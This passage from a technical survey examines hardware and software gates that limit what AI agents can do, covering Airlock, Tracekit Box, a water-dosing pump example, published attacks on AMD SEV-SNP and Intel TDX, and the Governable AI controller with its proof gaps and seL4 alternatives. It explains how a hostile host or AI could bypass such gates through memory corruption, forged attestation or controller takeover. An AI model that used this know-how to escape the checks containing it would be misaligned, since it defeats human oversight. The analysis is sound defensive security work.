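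The host program replaces fake credentials with real ones, much as Airlock does, but only for named sites and in one specified part of the request. If the agent requests any other site, the program waits up to two minutes for a person to approve the connection. The agent works on a copy of the user's files, and the signer must approve each changed file before the host program writes any of them back. If the signer stops responding, the host program refuses all further actions.

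The system passed all 13 scripted tests on a machine with hardware virtualization. They confirmed, for example, that the virtual machine had no network card and that a credential sent in the wrong part of a request did not get out. Ghosh has not yet measured the overhead or tested the system against a capable agent trying to escape.

Feeding the software large amounts of malformed input revealed nine flaws, which the project fixed. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong site while the record showed the permitted one. Airlock's supervisor faces a similar risk because it also inserts credentials into requests written by an untrusted agent.

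An attacker who controls the host can copy Tracekit Box's credentials and signing key, just as they could copy the safety kernel's key. In the runs that Ghosh reports, the signer and the host program used the same user account, so even another program under that account could have forged a record. Airlock is designed to protect the credentials and the log from an attacker who controls the host. If only the agent's kernel is compromised, the two designs offer similar protection, and Tracekit Box has the advantage of running on ordinary hardware.

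### From web requests to a pump

Airlock currently covers only network traffic and files. To use it for the dosing pump, a designer would first have to give the gate exclusive control of the pump's connection. In the prototype, the host assigned a physical network card to the gate's machine. Device assignment, a planned extension of CCA, lets a realm check a device's identity before using it and protects the path between them from the host. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Vera processor includes this extension.

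This protection ends at the network card. If the pump accepts unauthenticated commands from a network that the host can also reach, an attacker on the host can bypass Airlock and run the pump directly. To prevent this, the designer could connect the pump to the gate's card by a separate cable, or the pump could verify command-bound tokens. The gate's virtual machine could hold the signing key and issue those tokens. Simple motor boards, like the one on SCATE's rover, generally cannot prove their identity to a realm, so they would need a more capable controller in front of them.

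The gate would also have to interpret pump commands. The prototype's network policy checks the destination and the type of web request but not the dose, so it would treat 2.0 and 20 mL/min alike. A virtual device made for the pump could restrict commands to a few fixed fields, such as rate and duration, which would be easier to check than general web traffic. The log would need to change too, because it records when connections open and close, and one connection could carry hundreds of doses.

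To enforce a daily limit, the gate would need the rollback protection that Airlock treats as optional, because otherwise a hostile host could restore an old running total. Rules based on the condition of the water would also need sensor readings that neither the agent nor the host could falsify.

Airlock has no equivalent of RT-TEE's secure timer, so the host could still pause the gate's virtual machine just after the pump started, and the pump would then receive no stop command. The pump's own controller would have to enforce a maximum running time.

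## Attacks on confidential virtual machines from a hostile host

A gate in a confidential virtual machine, such as Airlock's, is only as strong as the processor and firmware that isolate it. Most of the evidence about this isolation comes from AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which cloud companies already sell, because Arm's version is only now reaching customers. Between October 2025 and May 2026, researchers published at least six attacks on these two systems, most of which needed only control of the host's software.

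### What AMD and Intel promise

SEV-SNP offers the owner of a virtual machine (the guest) confidentiality, integrity and attestation. Confidentiality means that the host cannot read the guest's memory, and integrity means that the host cannot change it unnoticed. To enforce integrity, the processor checks a Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page of memory.

TDX has the same aims but a different structure. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) explains that Intel concentrates enforcement in the TDX Module, firmware that runs with more privilege than the hypervisor and handles its sensitive requests. AMD divides enforcement between hardware checks and the Secure Processor, which also signs attestation reports.

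Under both designs, a hostile host still controls scheduling, interrupts and the placement of the guest's memory. It can also time the guest's operations and run its own code on the same core, where both use the same caches. Asad and colleagues note that AMD's threat model excludes side channels, which are leaks through timing and shared hardware.

Under AMD's threat model, whoever physically houses the machine is also trusted. In a public cloud, that is usually the company that runs the hypervisor. Customers therefore have to trust that company's staff not to tamper with the hardware, even though the threat model allows that the company's software may be hostile.

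### StackWarp and the skipped password check

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hostile host could alter what a guest on an AMD processor did without reading any of the guest's memory. The attack relies on hyperthreading, in which one processor core runs two streams of instructions on shared circuits. One stream is the guest's and the other is the attacker's.

One of the shared circuits helps manage the stack, the memory where a program keeps temporary values and the places it returns to after each function. An undocumented setting switches this circuit on and off, and AMD's processors failed to keep the two streams consistent when it changed. The host could use this to shift the guest's position in the stack by an amount it chose, so that the guest returned to the wrong place in its program or read the wrong value.

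| Target | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A library that makes RSA signatures | A faulty signature revealed the private key | 49 of 100 |
| OpenSSH, a remote login service | Login succeeded without the password | 7 of 10 |
| sudo, which grants administrator rights on Linux | An ordinary user became administrator | 16 of 20 |
| The Linux kernel | The kernel jumped to an address the attacker chose | 10 of 10 |

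The first three tests ran against protected guests. The last ran on a laptop processor that does not support confidential virtual machines, so it shows that the technique works on the kernel but not that it works against a protected guest.

The login result matters most for a credential gate. The server skipped the password comparison and treated an unrelated value as a success, so the attackers did not need to learn the password or forge anything. A gate for the dosing pump has the same structure, because one function verifies the token and the rest of the program acts on what it returns. An attacker who can change the returned value can send a 20 mL/min command with an invalid token. The signature, counter and expiry then provide no protection, however well designed.

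Zhang and colleagues did not attack a gate, and an attacker who did would first have to find the right moment in the gate's execution. But none of the failed login attempts crashed the server, and each successful one took less than eight seconds, so an attacker could try again.

This version of the attack would fail if the pump verified the token itself. But the confidential virtual machine might then act as the issuer, and the host could make it skip the policy check before signing, so the pump would receive a validly signed order for 20 mL/min. The RSA result threatens an issuer even more, because an attacker with the private key no longer needs the host. That attack depended on a particular way of calculating RSA signatures and required the issuer to sign the same message twice.

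The researchers found the underlying flaw in all eight processors they tested, from the first Zen generation to Zen 5, but only two support any version of AMD's encrypted virtual machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives stronger evidence about servers because it lists the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series as affected. The researchers ran the same kind of search on an Intel server with TDX and found no equivalent.

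AMD scored the flaw at 3.2 out of 10 (low) on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 (medium) on a newer one. The scale gives a lower score when an attacker needs administrator privileges. That makes sense for an ordinary server, where an administrator can already do almost anything, but confidential virtual machines are meant to keep out an attacker with those privileges, so a gate designer should not take the score as a measure of the danger.

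The researchers reported the flaw in March 2025. AMD released a fix in July as microcode, low-level code that changes how a processor carries out instructions, and the details became public in January 2026. Turning off hyperthreading also prevents the attack but reduces performance somewhat. A third option, AMD's shadow stack, keeps a protected copy of each return address and stops the program if the copy differs from the original. It catches attempts to redirect the program but not attacks that change only a value, such as the one on sudo.

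### BadFuse and the root secret

An issuer may decide whether to trust a gate by checking its attestation report, including the version of the firmware underneath it. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that an attacker can forge that version on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, the EPYC 7003 series (Milan).

AMD had designed its signing keys to prevent this. Each processor contains a secret root seed, burned into fuses at the factory, and the key that signs a report depends on both the seed and the firmware version. For one layer of firmware, the calculation starts from

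s(v) = H^(255−v)(root seed)

where H is a hash function, v is the version number and the exponent gives the number of times the processor applies H. Firmware at version 10 works from a value that the processor has hashed 245 times. Hashing it once more gives the value for version 9, but nobody can run the hash backwards to get the value for version 11. An attacker who breaks old firmware can therefore sign reports for that version and earlier ones, but cannot pretend to have a newer version. AMD repeats the scheme for three layers: the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode.

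Anyone who has the root seed can calculate the key for every version. Shen and Qin recovered the seed with software alone. They needed full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which a server's remote-management system can provide. Their first attack, MilanLaunchy, ran their own code on the Secure Processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. The second, BadFuse, exploited the circuit that controls the fuses. AMD had blocked software from reading the secret but not from writing to the same fuses, and they found two ways to work out the secret from the effects of those writes.

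With a forged report, an attacker can run an altered gate in an ordinary virtual machine and present it as the approved gate on fully updated hardware. An issuer that releases its signing key based on the report would give the key to the attacker. Each processor has its own seed, so the attacker must extract the seed from every processor they want to impersonate.

AMD received the BadFuse report on 8 April 2026 and replied on 29 April that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". AMD said that BadFuse first requires MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw the company had already disclosed. Shen and Qin print the reply in their appendix. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) adds that the company dealt with MilanLaunchy in 2021 and that the attack does not work on firmware from that update onwards.

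AMD's answer is weak when the host is hostile. The flaw is in start-up code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, and that code does not stop anyone from reinstalling old firmware. Shen and Qin explain that the 2021 update protected SEV-SNP customers through the versioned keys, which let customers see from the attestation report what firmware was running. BadFuse defeats those keys, so it removes the protection AMD's answer relies on.

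### TEE.fail and the memory bus

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted keys from current Intel and AMD servers by recording the traffic between the processor and its memory. They built the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

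The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but on these servers the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can learn to recognise recurring values without breaking the cipher. Chuang and colleagues say that an earlier Intel design for personal computers lacked this weakness, and that makers gave up the stronger encryption to extend protection from 512 MB of memory to 1 TB.

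The researchers recovered an Intel server's key for certifying attestation reports, which let them sign false TDX reports on any computer. Intel's system had rated the server as fully up to date. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the victim's building. They can buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and sign reports for a fake gate anywhere, unless the issuer also checks which machine the report comes from. The team also passed Nvidia's attestation for confidential computing while running AI workloads with no protection, by presenting a report from another computer.

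An attack on AMD's Zen 5 servers extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The program used OpenSSL's constant-time code, which avoids revealing a key through its timing or its pattern of memory use. AMD's newer processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but someone with a probe on the memory connection can still see the traffic.

AMD and Intel both say the attack is out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, because its threat model for SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the work, which covers 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, does not change the company's earlier position. Both companies reason that these servers belong in data centres, whose operators provide the physical security. Asad and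 colleagues accept this reasoning and say such attacks confirm the decision to exclude physical access from the threat model.

Chuang and colleagues answer that many customers use this technology so that they don't have to trust the operator. They cite blockchain networks that let anyone with a valid attestation report join, wherever the machine is. BuilderNet, one of the systems they broke, processes transactions worth millions of dollars a month. They also argue that the low price of the equipment undermines the common assurance that only a well-funded laboratory could carry out such an attack.

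The makers are right about what they promised, but their promise is better suited to a cloud company's guarded server rooms than to less secure sites. A computer that controls a dosing pump, for example, may sit in a roadside cabinet with a simple lock. An intruder there could also tamper with the pump directly, but stolen keys can keep working after the intruder has left.

AMD does not always apply the boundary strictly. In its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), it declined to fix another physical attack on memory. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that also needs physical access, but the company supplied firmware updates for it as an extra layer of defence.

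### RMPocalypse, Fabricked and TDXRay

Two attacks on AMD's processors target the Reverse Map Table while the machine is setting it up. The table protects itself once it is running, but it needs other protection during start-up. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes a gap in that protection that could let a hostile hypervisor undermine the entire table with a single 8-byte change. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) achieves a similar result by misdirecting messages that the Secure Processor sends to memory. This attack also requires control of the motherboard's start-up firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted.

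Either attack let the host read and change the guest's memory and falsify the attestation report. An attacker could therefore copy a gate's keys, rewrite its policy and still show the issuer the expected hash, which is as bad for the gate as having no isolation.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines a more limited problem in Intel's TDX. A host can observe which small blocks of memory a guest uses and sometimes infer secrets from the pattern, but it cannot change the guest's memory this way.

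| Attack | Public since | Product | Access needed | What it broke | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Integrity, confidentiality and attestation | Firmware updates, which depend on the processor generation |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Integrity, confidentiality and attestation | AMD acknowledged the flaw, CVE-2025-54510; the researchers propose two mitigations |
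| TDXRay | April 2026 | Intel TDX | Hypervisor | Confidentiality, through patterns of memory use | Changes to the guest's software |

The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD gave RMPocalypse a severity score of 5.9, although the researchers' attack succeeded every time. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the server vendor Thomas-Krenn, lists the available updates for each EPYC generation. The April date for Fabricked comes from Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. An operator who relies on SEV-SNP should confirm with the server's maker that a fix for Fabricked is available and installed.

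In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made AMD's Secure Processor write values chosen by the hypervisor. *TDXploit* describes how a host can bypass the protection in Intel's TDX Module against running a guest one instruction at a time. Intel had already strengthened that protection once. Running a guest this way does not break it by itself, but it makes other attacks much more precise.

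Intel and AMD treat TDXRay as a problem for software developers to fix. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that guest software can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) describes the techniques as known and outside its threat model, and recommends constant-time code. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that a monitor inside the guest could detect the surveillance from unusual counts of page faults and cache misses. They also propose a change to the processor's caches that would remove the timing signal that two of their techniques rely on.

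### Leaked secrets and altered decisions

The damage from a leak depends on what the gate stores. TDXRay would reveal little of value about a gate that holds only a public key, beyond perhaps the timing of doses. A leak is much more serious for an issuer or a gate that uses a keyed checksum, because it stores a secret that can produce valid tokens.

StackWarp, RMPocalypse and Fabricked break the virtual machine's integrity. They let a host change the result of a check, so even a gate that holds no secrets could pass a forbidden command. An operator can replace a leaked key once somebody notices the leak, but cannot undo a forbidden command that has already released disinfectant into the water.

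Attestation keys do not fit neatly into this division. TEE.fail and BadFuse begin as leaks, but the stolen secret lets an attacker impersonate a protected gate. Even a gate that stores no secrets of its own is therefore exposed if other components rely on its attestation report to trust it.

### What updates can repair

Firmware or microcode can remove a flaw only if it controls the faulty part. AMD repaired StackWarp with microcode and RMPocalypse with firmware. But for TEE.fail, Intel has told the researchers that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current processors, so full protection will need new hardware.

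Fixing BadFuse probably also requires new processors. Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the secret fuses, making error checking of their contents mandatory, and changing the start-up code. The start-up code cannot be changed on a finished chip, and AMD has announced no fix for the Milan processors already in use.

Even an effective patch protects only the machines that install it. *CVE-2025-29943*, the StackWarp page from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, still lists the microcode packages for two released versions as vulnerable. Only a newer branch has the fix, in a package dated September 2026, 14 months after AMD released the microcode. Server owners can also get the microcode through their motherboard's firmware, so the Debian list does not show how many machines remain exposed.

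Whoever controls a hostile host has no reason to install the patch, so the gate's owner has to check for it from outside and refuse to send keys or commands to any machine that lacks it.

### Checking the version and the machine

Attestation reports let an issuer check whether a processor has the fix for a known attack. For StackWarp, AMD publishes the lowest safe microcode version for most of the affected processors, and an issuer can reject any report with a lower one. AMD gives no such version for the EPYC 8004 series. AMD's December 2025 firmware fix for the physical attack on Milan processors did not change the bootloader's version number, so a verifier has to check a separate bit in the report to see whether that fix is present.

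Version checks should work even against RMPocalypse. That attack falsifies the hash of the guest's software, but the processor still signs the report with the key for the firmware version it is actually running. An issuer that requires the patched version would reject the report. BadFuse defeats the check because the attacker can sign reports for any version. An issuer whose credentials control a high-risk actuator should therefore refuse reports from Milan processors, or accept them only from machines that have remained in trusted custody.

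The main response to TEE.fail is to restrict which machines are trusted. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects have begun checking that servers are in known data centres, and that others are drawing up lists of individual processors they will accept. A water company could easily make such a list, since it knows which server it bought for the pump. A key extracted from any other machine would then be useless. The list does not help if an approved server has an unpatched flaw and the attacker controls its host software, or if the attacker can open its case. A previous owner of a second-hand Milan server might also have copied its root seed, which stays the same for the life of the processor.

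Keys that expire quickly limit the damage from a leak. If the issuer's signing key lasts an hour, an attacker who extracts it can forge commands only until the pump stops accepting that key. But the issuer usually has to present an attestation report to get the next key, so an attacker who can forge reports can renew the key as often as the real issuer. Short lifetimes also don't stop StackWarp's attack on a check, because no key leaves the machine in that attack.

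### Formal verification

Researchers keep finding flaws in these systems, which raises the question of whether anyone could prove them correct. Weerasena and colleagues, one of whom works at AMD, built a mathematical model of AMD's encrypted virtual machines from the published specification. The model includes features that SEV-SNP added, such as page validation. They used automated tools to check that properties such as confidentiality and integrity hold in every state the model can reach.

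A proof of this kind can find mistakes in the specification before anyone builds a chip, but it cannot show that the finished processor follows the specification. The attacks exploited differences between the two, so a model based on the documents would not include the behaviour they relied on. StackWarp used a setting that AMD had not documented. In Fabricked, the processor gave one set of routing rules priority over another, contrary to the documentation.

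Reviewers of the code have found flaws that a proof about the specification might miss. Weerasena and colleagues describe a Google review of TDX that identified 81 possible routes of attack and confirmed 10 flaws. In a later review of TDX 1.5, Google got little from conventional code-analysis tools and also tried using language models to look for vulnerabilities. According to the later report, Microsoft and Intel had also found several flaws in that version's TDX Module.

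Complete verification is more realistic for firmware such as the TDX Module than for the processor beneath it, and Intel can replace the firmware when a reviewer finds a mistake. But a gate also depends on the processor's caches, internal connections and undocumented settings. Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse and test the whole mechanism applies to these too, and outsiders can't meet it while manufacturers keep parts of the design secret.

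## The Governable AI proposal, a separate controller with measured boot

A gate on its own computer shares no processor or memory with the AI system, so an attacker who controls the AI's machine cannot reach it through shared caches or a hostile hypervisor. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose such a gate and offer a formal proof to support their claim that it would hold against an AI with "infinite intelligence" that wants the worst possible outcome. However, the proof does not cover an attack on the gate's own operating system while it is running.

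### A car whose AI cannot reach the brakes

The main example in the Governable AI proposal is an AI system that drives a car. The AI runs on one device, and only a second device, the controller, is connected to the steering, motors and brakes. The AI has to send its commands to the controller, where a program called the rule enforcement module (REM) checks each one against a set of rules and the car's current state.

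The REM can correct a command as well as drop it. For example, one rule caps the steering angle according to the car's speed. If the cap at 100 km/h is 5 degrees and the AI requests 30, the REM sends 5 to the steering. If there is no safe substitute under the rules, it sends nothing.

The cameras, radar and GPS also connect to the controller, so a compromised AI cannot make a bad command look correct by sending false readings. SCATE's checker can be fooled this way if Linux relays the rover's sensor data.

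An AI that sends no commands is harder to handle. Wang and colleagues treat silence as a "no operation" command, and their proof requires the rules to replace it with an acceptable action, such as braking for an obstacle. But the REM's published logic starts when a message arrives, so the controller would need its own timer to apply the rules during silence.

### Signed rules and unsigned commands

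Specialists, such as transport experts, write the rules in near-natural language, and a public body approves them. An authorized person then signs them with a USB hardware keystore on a computer that stays offline. A second offline computer is used to sign the REM's code in the same way. The rules can require signatures from several people, and the REM checks the version number and signature of each update before accepting it.

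An interpreter inside the REM translates the approved text into formal rules. If it mistranslates a sentence, the car follows a rule that nobody approved, even though the signature is genuine. Translating the text before signing would let the signers check the result and would remove the interpreter from the controller.

Individual commands are not signed. The controller accepts any command from the AI's connection and relies on the rules to make it safe. An attacker who controls the AI's host can therefore send any command the rules allow without stealing a credential.

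A command-bound token would also let the controller check who issued a command. An issuer on a third machine would sign the token, and the controller would verify it before applying the rules. If the REM then reduced the steering angle from 30 degrees to 5, the issuer's signature would no longer match the command. That would not matter if the controller made the final check, but a steering motor that also verified tokens would reject the corrected command unless the controller signed it. The controller would also need separate code to store the last accepted counter, because Wang and colleagues do not let the REM's decision functions keep memory between commands.

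### Three assumptions and nine attack paths

Wang and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The AI system and the equipment it controls run on physically separate devices.
- Attacks come only through software and networks. This excludes, for example, a robot that solders the AI's output to the steering circuit.
- People can write rules that keep the equipment safe from foreseeable risks if the gate fully enforces them.

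The third assumption is demanding, because commands that are safe separately can be dangerous together. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in PX4, a widely used program for flying drones. PX4 lets an operator set the maximum pitch rate, how fast the drone may tilt forwards or backwards, as high as 1,800 degrees per second. Earlier researchers found that 221 degrees per second, just above the default limit of 220, could crash the drone when two other settings were high. A rule that checked each setting separately would miss this. Wang and colleagues leave it to the people who write the rules to make them adequate, and concentrate on whether an AI can evade the rules.

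The Governable AI proposal then lists nine ways to defeat the design and answers each. The "trusted computing platform" in the table is the TPM together with the firmware and software that check the controller as it starts.

| Path | Attack | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Exploit a flaw in the REM | Keep the REM simple, test it exhaustively and verify it formally |
| P2 | Exploit a gap in the rules | Assume adequate rules |
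| P3 | Reach the actuators without the REM | The controller's operating system gives only the REM access, so blocking P5 blocks P3 |
| P4 | Alter the REM | Check its signature before loading it; this depends on P6 |
| P5 | Take over the controller's operating system | Check the system with the trusted computing platform |
| P6 | Take over the trusted computing platform | The platform protects itself if there are no physical attacks |
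| P7 | Alter the signing software | Protect the signing computers in the same way as the REM |
| P8 | Alter the rules | Check their signature; this depends on P4, P7 and P9 |
| P9 | Steal a signing key | Keep the key inside its chip |

The answer to P3 matters most for a gate because it is the proposal's argument for complete mediation. That argument depends entirely on P5, so anyone who takes over the controller's operating system can bypass the REM.

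For P1, the Governable AI proposal suggests building the REM on an established rule engine such as Drools. But Drools is a large Java program, and the controller would need a Java runtime. That would make exhaustive testing and formal verification much harder than the description of a simple REM suggests.

### The formal proof, step by step

Let REM be the program the signer approved, m the program the controller loads, and qr an adequate set of rules. The AI sends command c when the car is in state s. With some of the notation simplified, the argument runs as follows:

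1. Before loading m, the controller uses the public key to recover the hash that the signer signed, and compares it with the hash of m:

   verify(sign(hash(REM), private key), public key) = hash(m)

2. Only the matching private key can produce a signature that passes, and different programs have different hashes. Therefore m = REM.
3. The same reasoning applies to the rules, so the controller has loaded qr.
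4. By definition, the REM turns any command c into rectify(c, qr, s), the corrected command.
5. By the third assumption, rectify(c, qr, s) is acceptable for every command and every state.
6. Therefore m(c, qr, s) is always acceptable.

The AI's only role in this argument is to supply the command c. Step 5 covers every possible c, so the AI gains nothing by choosing its commands cleverly.

The printed proof has some minor errors, including a final step that cites itself as a premise, but they are easy to repair. The proof also idealizes signatures by assuming that verification returns the original hash. Verification in Ed25519, one of the signature schemes the paper mentions, returns only a yes or no. The usual assumption that nobody can forge a signature would serve the same purpose.

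A more serious problem is the definition of m as the program "actually loaded and executed". Steps 1 and 2 establish which program the controller loaded. Step 6 covers how the processor handles every later command, so it also depends on the premise that nobody changes the program, the rules or the data they use while the controller is running. Wang and colleagues do not state or prove this.

The proof also covers only the REM's output. It contains no premise or conclusion that the steering receives commands only from the REM, so complete mediation depends on the informal answers to P3 and P5.

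### Attacks after the software has loaded

Wang and colleagues say that the trusted computing platform blocks P5, and they cite the Linux Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) as an established example. *IMA and EVM Concepts* distinguishes IMA's measurement function, which adds a hash of each file to a record like the one that measured boot keeps, from appraisal, which refuses to open or run a file whose signature or hash is wrong. Both happen when a program first accesses a file. The documentation warns that an attack that changes memory afterwards "will not be detected", and gives the example of an attacker who changes a flag in memory to turn appraisal off.

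An attacker can subvert the program without changing its code. *SoK* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) describes attacks that corrupt a program's memory so that it runs pieces of its own code in an unintended order. Other attacks alter only data. In the car, an attacker would only need to change the maximum steering angle in memory from 5 to 30 degrees. The REM's file, the signed rules on the disk and the hashes of both would stay the same.

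These attacks fall within the threat model. The second assumption excludes physical attacks but allows software and network attacks, and the paper's hypothetical AI knows the source code and can find every vulnerability. The controller must process messages from that AI, so a flaw in the software that receives them could let the AI take over the operating system. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the operating system could reach the actuators or change the REM's commands. Their answer to P5 prevents Linux from starting with altered files but does not prevent an attack on a flaw in unaltered Linux.

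The Governable AI paper calculates that guessing a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years, even if 8 billion people each contributed a 128-core processor. That is a good reason to trust the signatures, but an attacker who exploits a software flaw doesn't need to guess the key. Greater intelligence could help an attacker a great deal in finding such flaws, though it would not help much with guessing.

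In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton, or HatMan, against safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center notes that the US government has attributed the malware to a Russian state research institute. According to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the malware modified the controller's firmware in memory and let the attackers run code by sending specially made network packets. Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* reports that the manufacturer found a previously unknown firmware flaw that had helped the attackers. These controllers were not AI gates, but they show that a separate device with a narrow safety role can still have an exploitable flaw.

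Some defences operate while a program runs. Control-flow integrity checks that each jump goes to an expected place, and recent Arm and Intel processors support it in hardware. Control-flow attestation sends another machine a signed record of the program's path for inspection. Ammar and colleagues caution that complete rules for control-flow integrity are hard to write, and an attack that changes only data may follow a path the rules allow. Attestation may also reveal an attack only after the steering has moved, unless the steering waits for the other machine's answer.

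### Tests on small maps and a Linux prototype

Wang and colleagues tested the REM's corrections with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to plan a route through a grid with some impassable squares. When it chose an impassable square, the REM returned an explanation of the error and a prompt to try again. The researchers generated 10 random maps for each grid size and ran the test 10 times on each map.

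| Grid | Successful routes without the REM | Successful routes with the REM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

The REM prevented illegal moves, and its feedback helped the model find a route. But the model was trying to complete the task, so these results provide no evidence about an AI that attacks the controller. A real driving system would also have less time to retry a rejected command.

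The security tests used Linux with IMA in enforcement mode. After the researchers altered the REM's file, Linux would not run it, and after they altered the rules, Linux would not open them. These tests support the answers to P4 and P8 for files on disk, but they did not include changes to the REM or the rules in memory.

An attacker might also restore an old version of the REM that has a known flaw. Local appraisal would accept it if its signature were still valid. According to the IMA documentation, the machine that inspects the measurement record is responsible for detecting approved but outdated software. Wang and colleagues describe a version check for the rules but not for the REM's code.

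For the bypass test, the researchers added a small program to the Linux kernel that allowed only the REM's process to open the actuator device. When a process named "malicious_ai" tried to open it, the kernel blocked the attempt. The test process ran on the controller, so it represented an attacker who had already got a program onto that machine. The restriction applies even to a process with administrator rights, but an attacker who controls the kernel can remove it. The result therefore depends on P5 already being blocked. The researchers have not yet tested the design in a car or against an outside team.

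### A smaller controller built on seL4

The best reply to this criticism is that the controller does not need Linux. A steering gate could accept one fixed-length message containing an angle, an acceleration and a braking force, and reject everything else. The AI could send it over a serial cable, so the controller would need no general networking software. The REM already suits this approach because the Governable AI proposal restricts its inputs and decision functions so that tools can check every path through the code.

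The controller would still need a kernel to separate the REM from its drivers. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small kernel that leaves drivers and networking to separate programs. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. On some processors, they have also proved that the compiled code matches the C code, and that one program cannot change another's data (integrity) or learn its secrets (confidentiality) without permission. They report no functional defects in the 10,000 lines of verified code since completing the first proof in 2009, although they have found small defects in unverified parts.

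With seL4, a designer could allow only the REM to access the steering registers. An attacker who took over the program that receives the AI's messages would then be confined to that program. This would provide much of what the Governable AI proof lacks, because seL4's guarantees apply while the software runs. Boot checks would still be useful, since seL4's proofs apply only once the kernel has loaded correctly.

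Those proofs also assume that the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Devices that access memory directly could overwrite the kernel, so they must be absent or behave correctly. Somebody therefore has to verify their drivers, and a steering gate would be easier to justify with a simple serial port than with a network card. The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing, but this matters less for a gate that holds only public keys.

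The proofs apply only to particular processors and settings. seL4's *Verified Configurations* gave this status in May 2026:

| Processor and board | Proved beyond functional correctness |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite | Integrity, confidentiality, compiled code and system setup |
| 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive | Integrity and confidentiality |
| 64-bit Arm, Jetson TX2 | Integrity proof in progress |
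| 64-bit x86 | None listed |

A builder who wants integrity proved today would therefore choose the older 32-bit Arm board or the RISC-V board. seL4's developers have also found defects in unverified configurations, including the multicore one.

A kernel proof also does not show that the REM is correct. If the REM misreads a negative steering angle, seL4 will protect the faulty program without correcting the mistake. A narrow message format reduces this risk, and a designer can verify the code that reads it. DARPA's *HACMS*, an account of a US military research programme, describes combining separated software with verified message readers on drones and other vehicles.

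DARPA let a team of professional attackers test an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter, and they took over its flight computer. Researchers then divided its software into protected partitions and rebuilt parts of it with formal methods. The attackers had six weeks to try again and failed. DARPA then gave them access to the camera's partition, but they could not get out of it, even during a flight with two test pilots on board. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the helicopter's mission computer ran on seL4, with flight control on a separate board. The exercise is stronger evidence than the Governable AI prototype offers, because skilled attackers began inside the machine they were trying to take over. The partitions held against that team, but the exercise did not test the rules of a driving gate.

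Amorim and colleagues combined seL4 with a checker for drone commands. They assume an attacker who controls both the ground station and the drone's networking software. This attacker can send a correctly authenticated order to open the parachute while the drone is climbing, which could damage the drone. The checker compares the order with the drone's state, and seL4 prevents the networking software from bypassing the checker.

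Amorim and colleagues tried three types of harmful command in simulation, and the checker detected all three. The complete design increased the average message delay from 3.42 to 4.06 ms with one flight program and from 1.01 to 6.94 ms with another. They attribute most of the added delay to how they passed messages between the two parts. They did not attack the isolation itself, and they used an emulated 64-bit Arm computer that is not among seL4's verified configurations.

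### Compromise of the AI's machine and of the controller

Governable AI can survive a complete compromise of the AI's host. The attacker can send any command, but the controller still applies the signed rules using sensor readings it collects itself. The attacker can't sign new rules or bypass the controller to reach the brakes. They can still choose the worst permitted command at every moment, or send nothing, so the rules have to keep the car safe in both cases.

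These protections fail if an attacker compromises the controller. The attacker can then replace the rules in memory, falsify the sensor readings and send commands directly to the steering, and the TPM's record may still look normal. The private signing keys remain safe on their USB devices, so the attacker cannot create a permanent replacement that passes the signature check. A restart would therefore remove changes made only in memory, but it would also reload the flawed software, which the attacker could exploit again.

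## Toyota steering that rejects unauthenticated messages

Some Toyota cars check steering commands inside the steering control unit, the small computer that drives the power-steering motor. The unit ignores any lane-keeping command that lacks a valid authentication code. Toyota has sold such cars since the 2021 model year. Much of the public evidence about the check comes from owners trying to bypass it.

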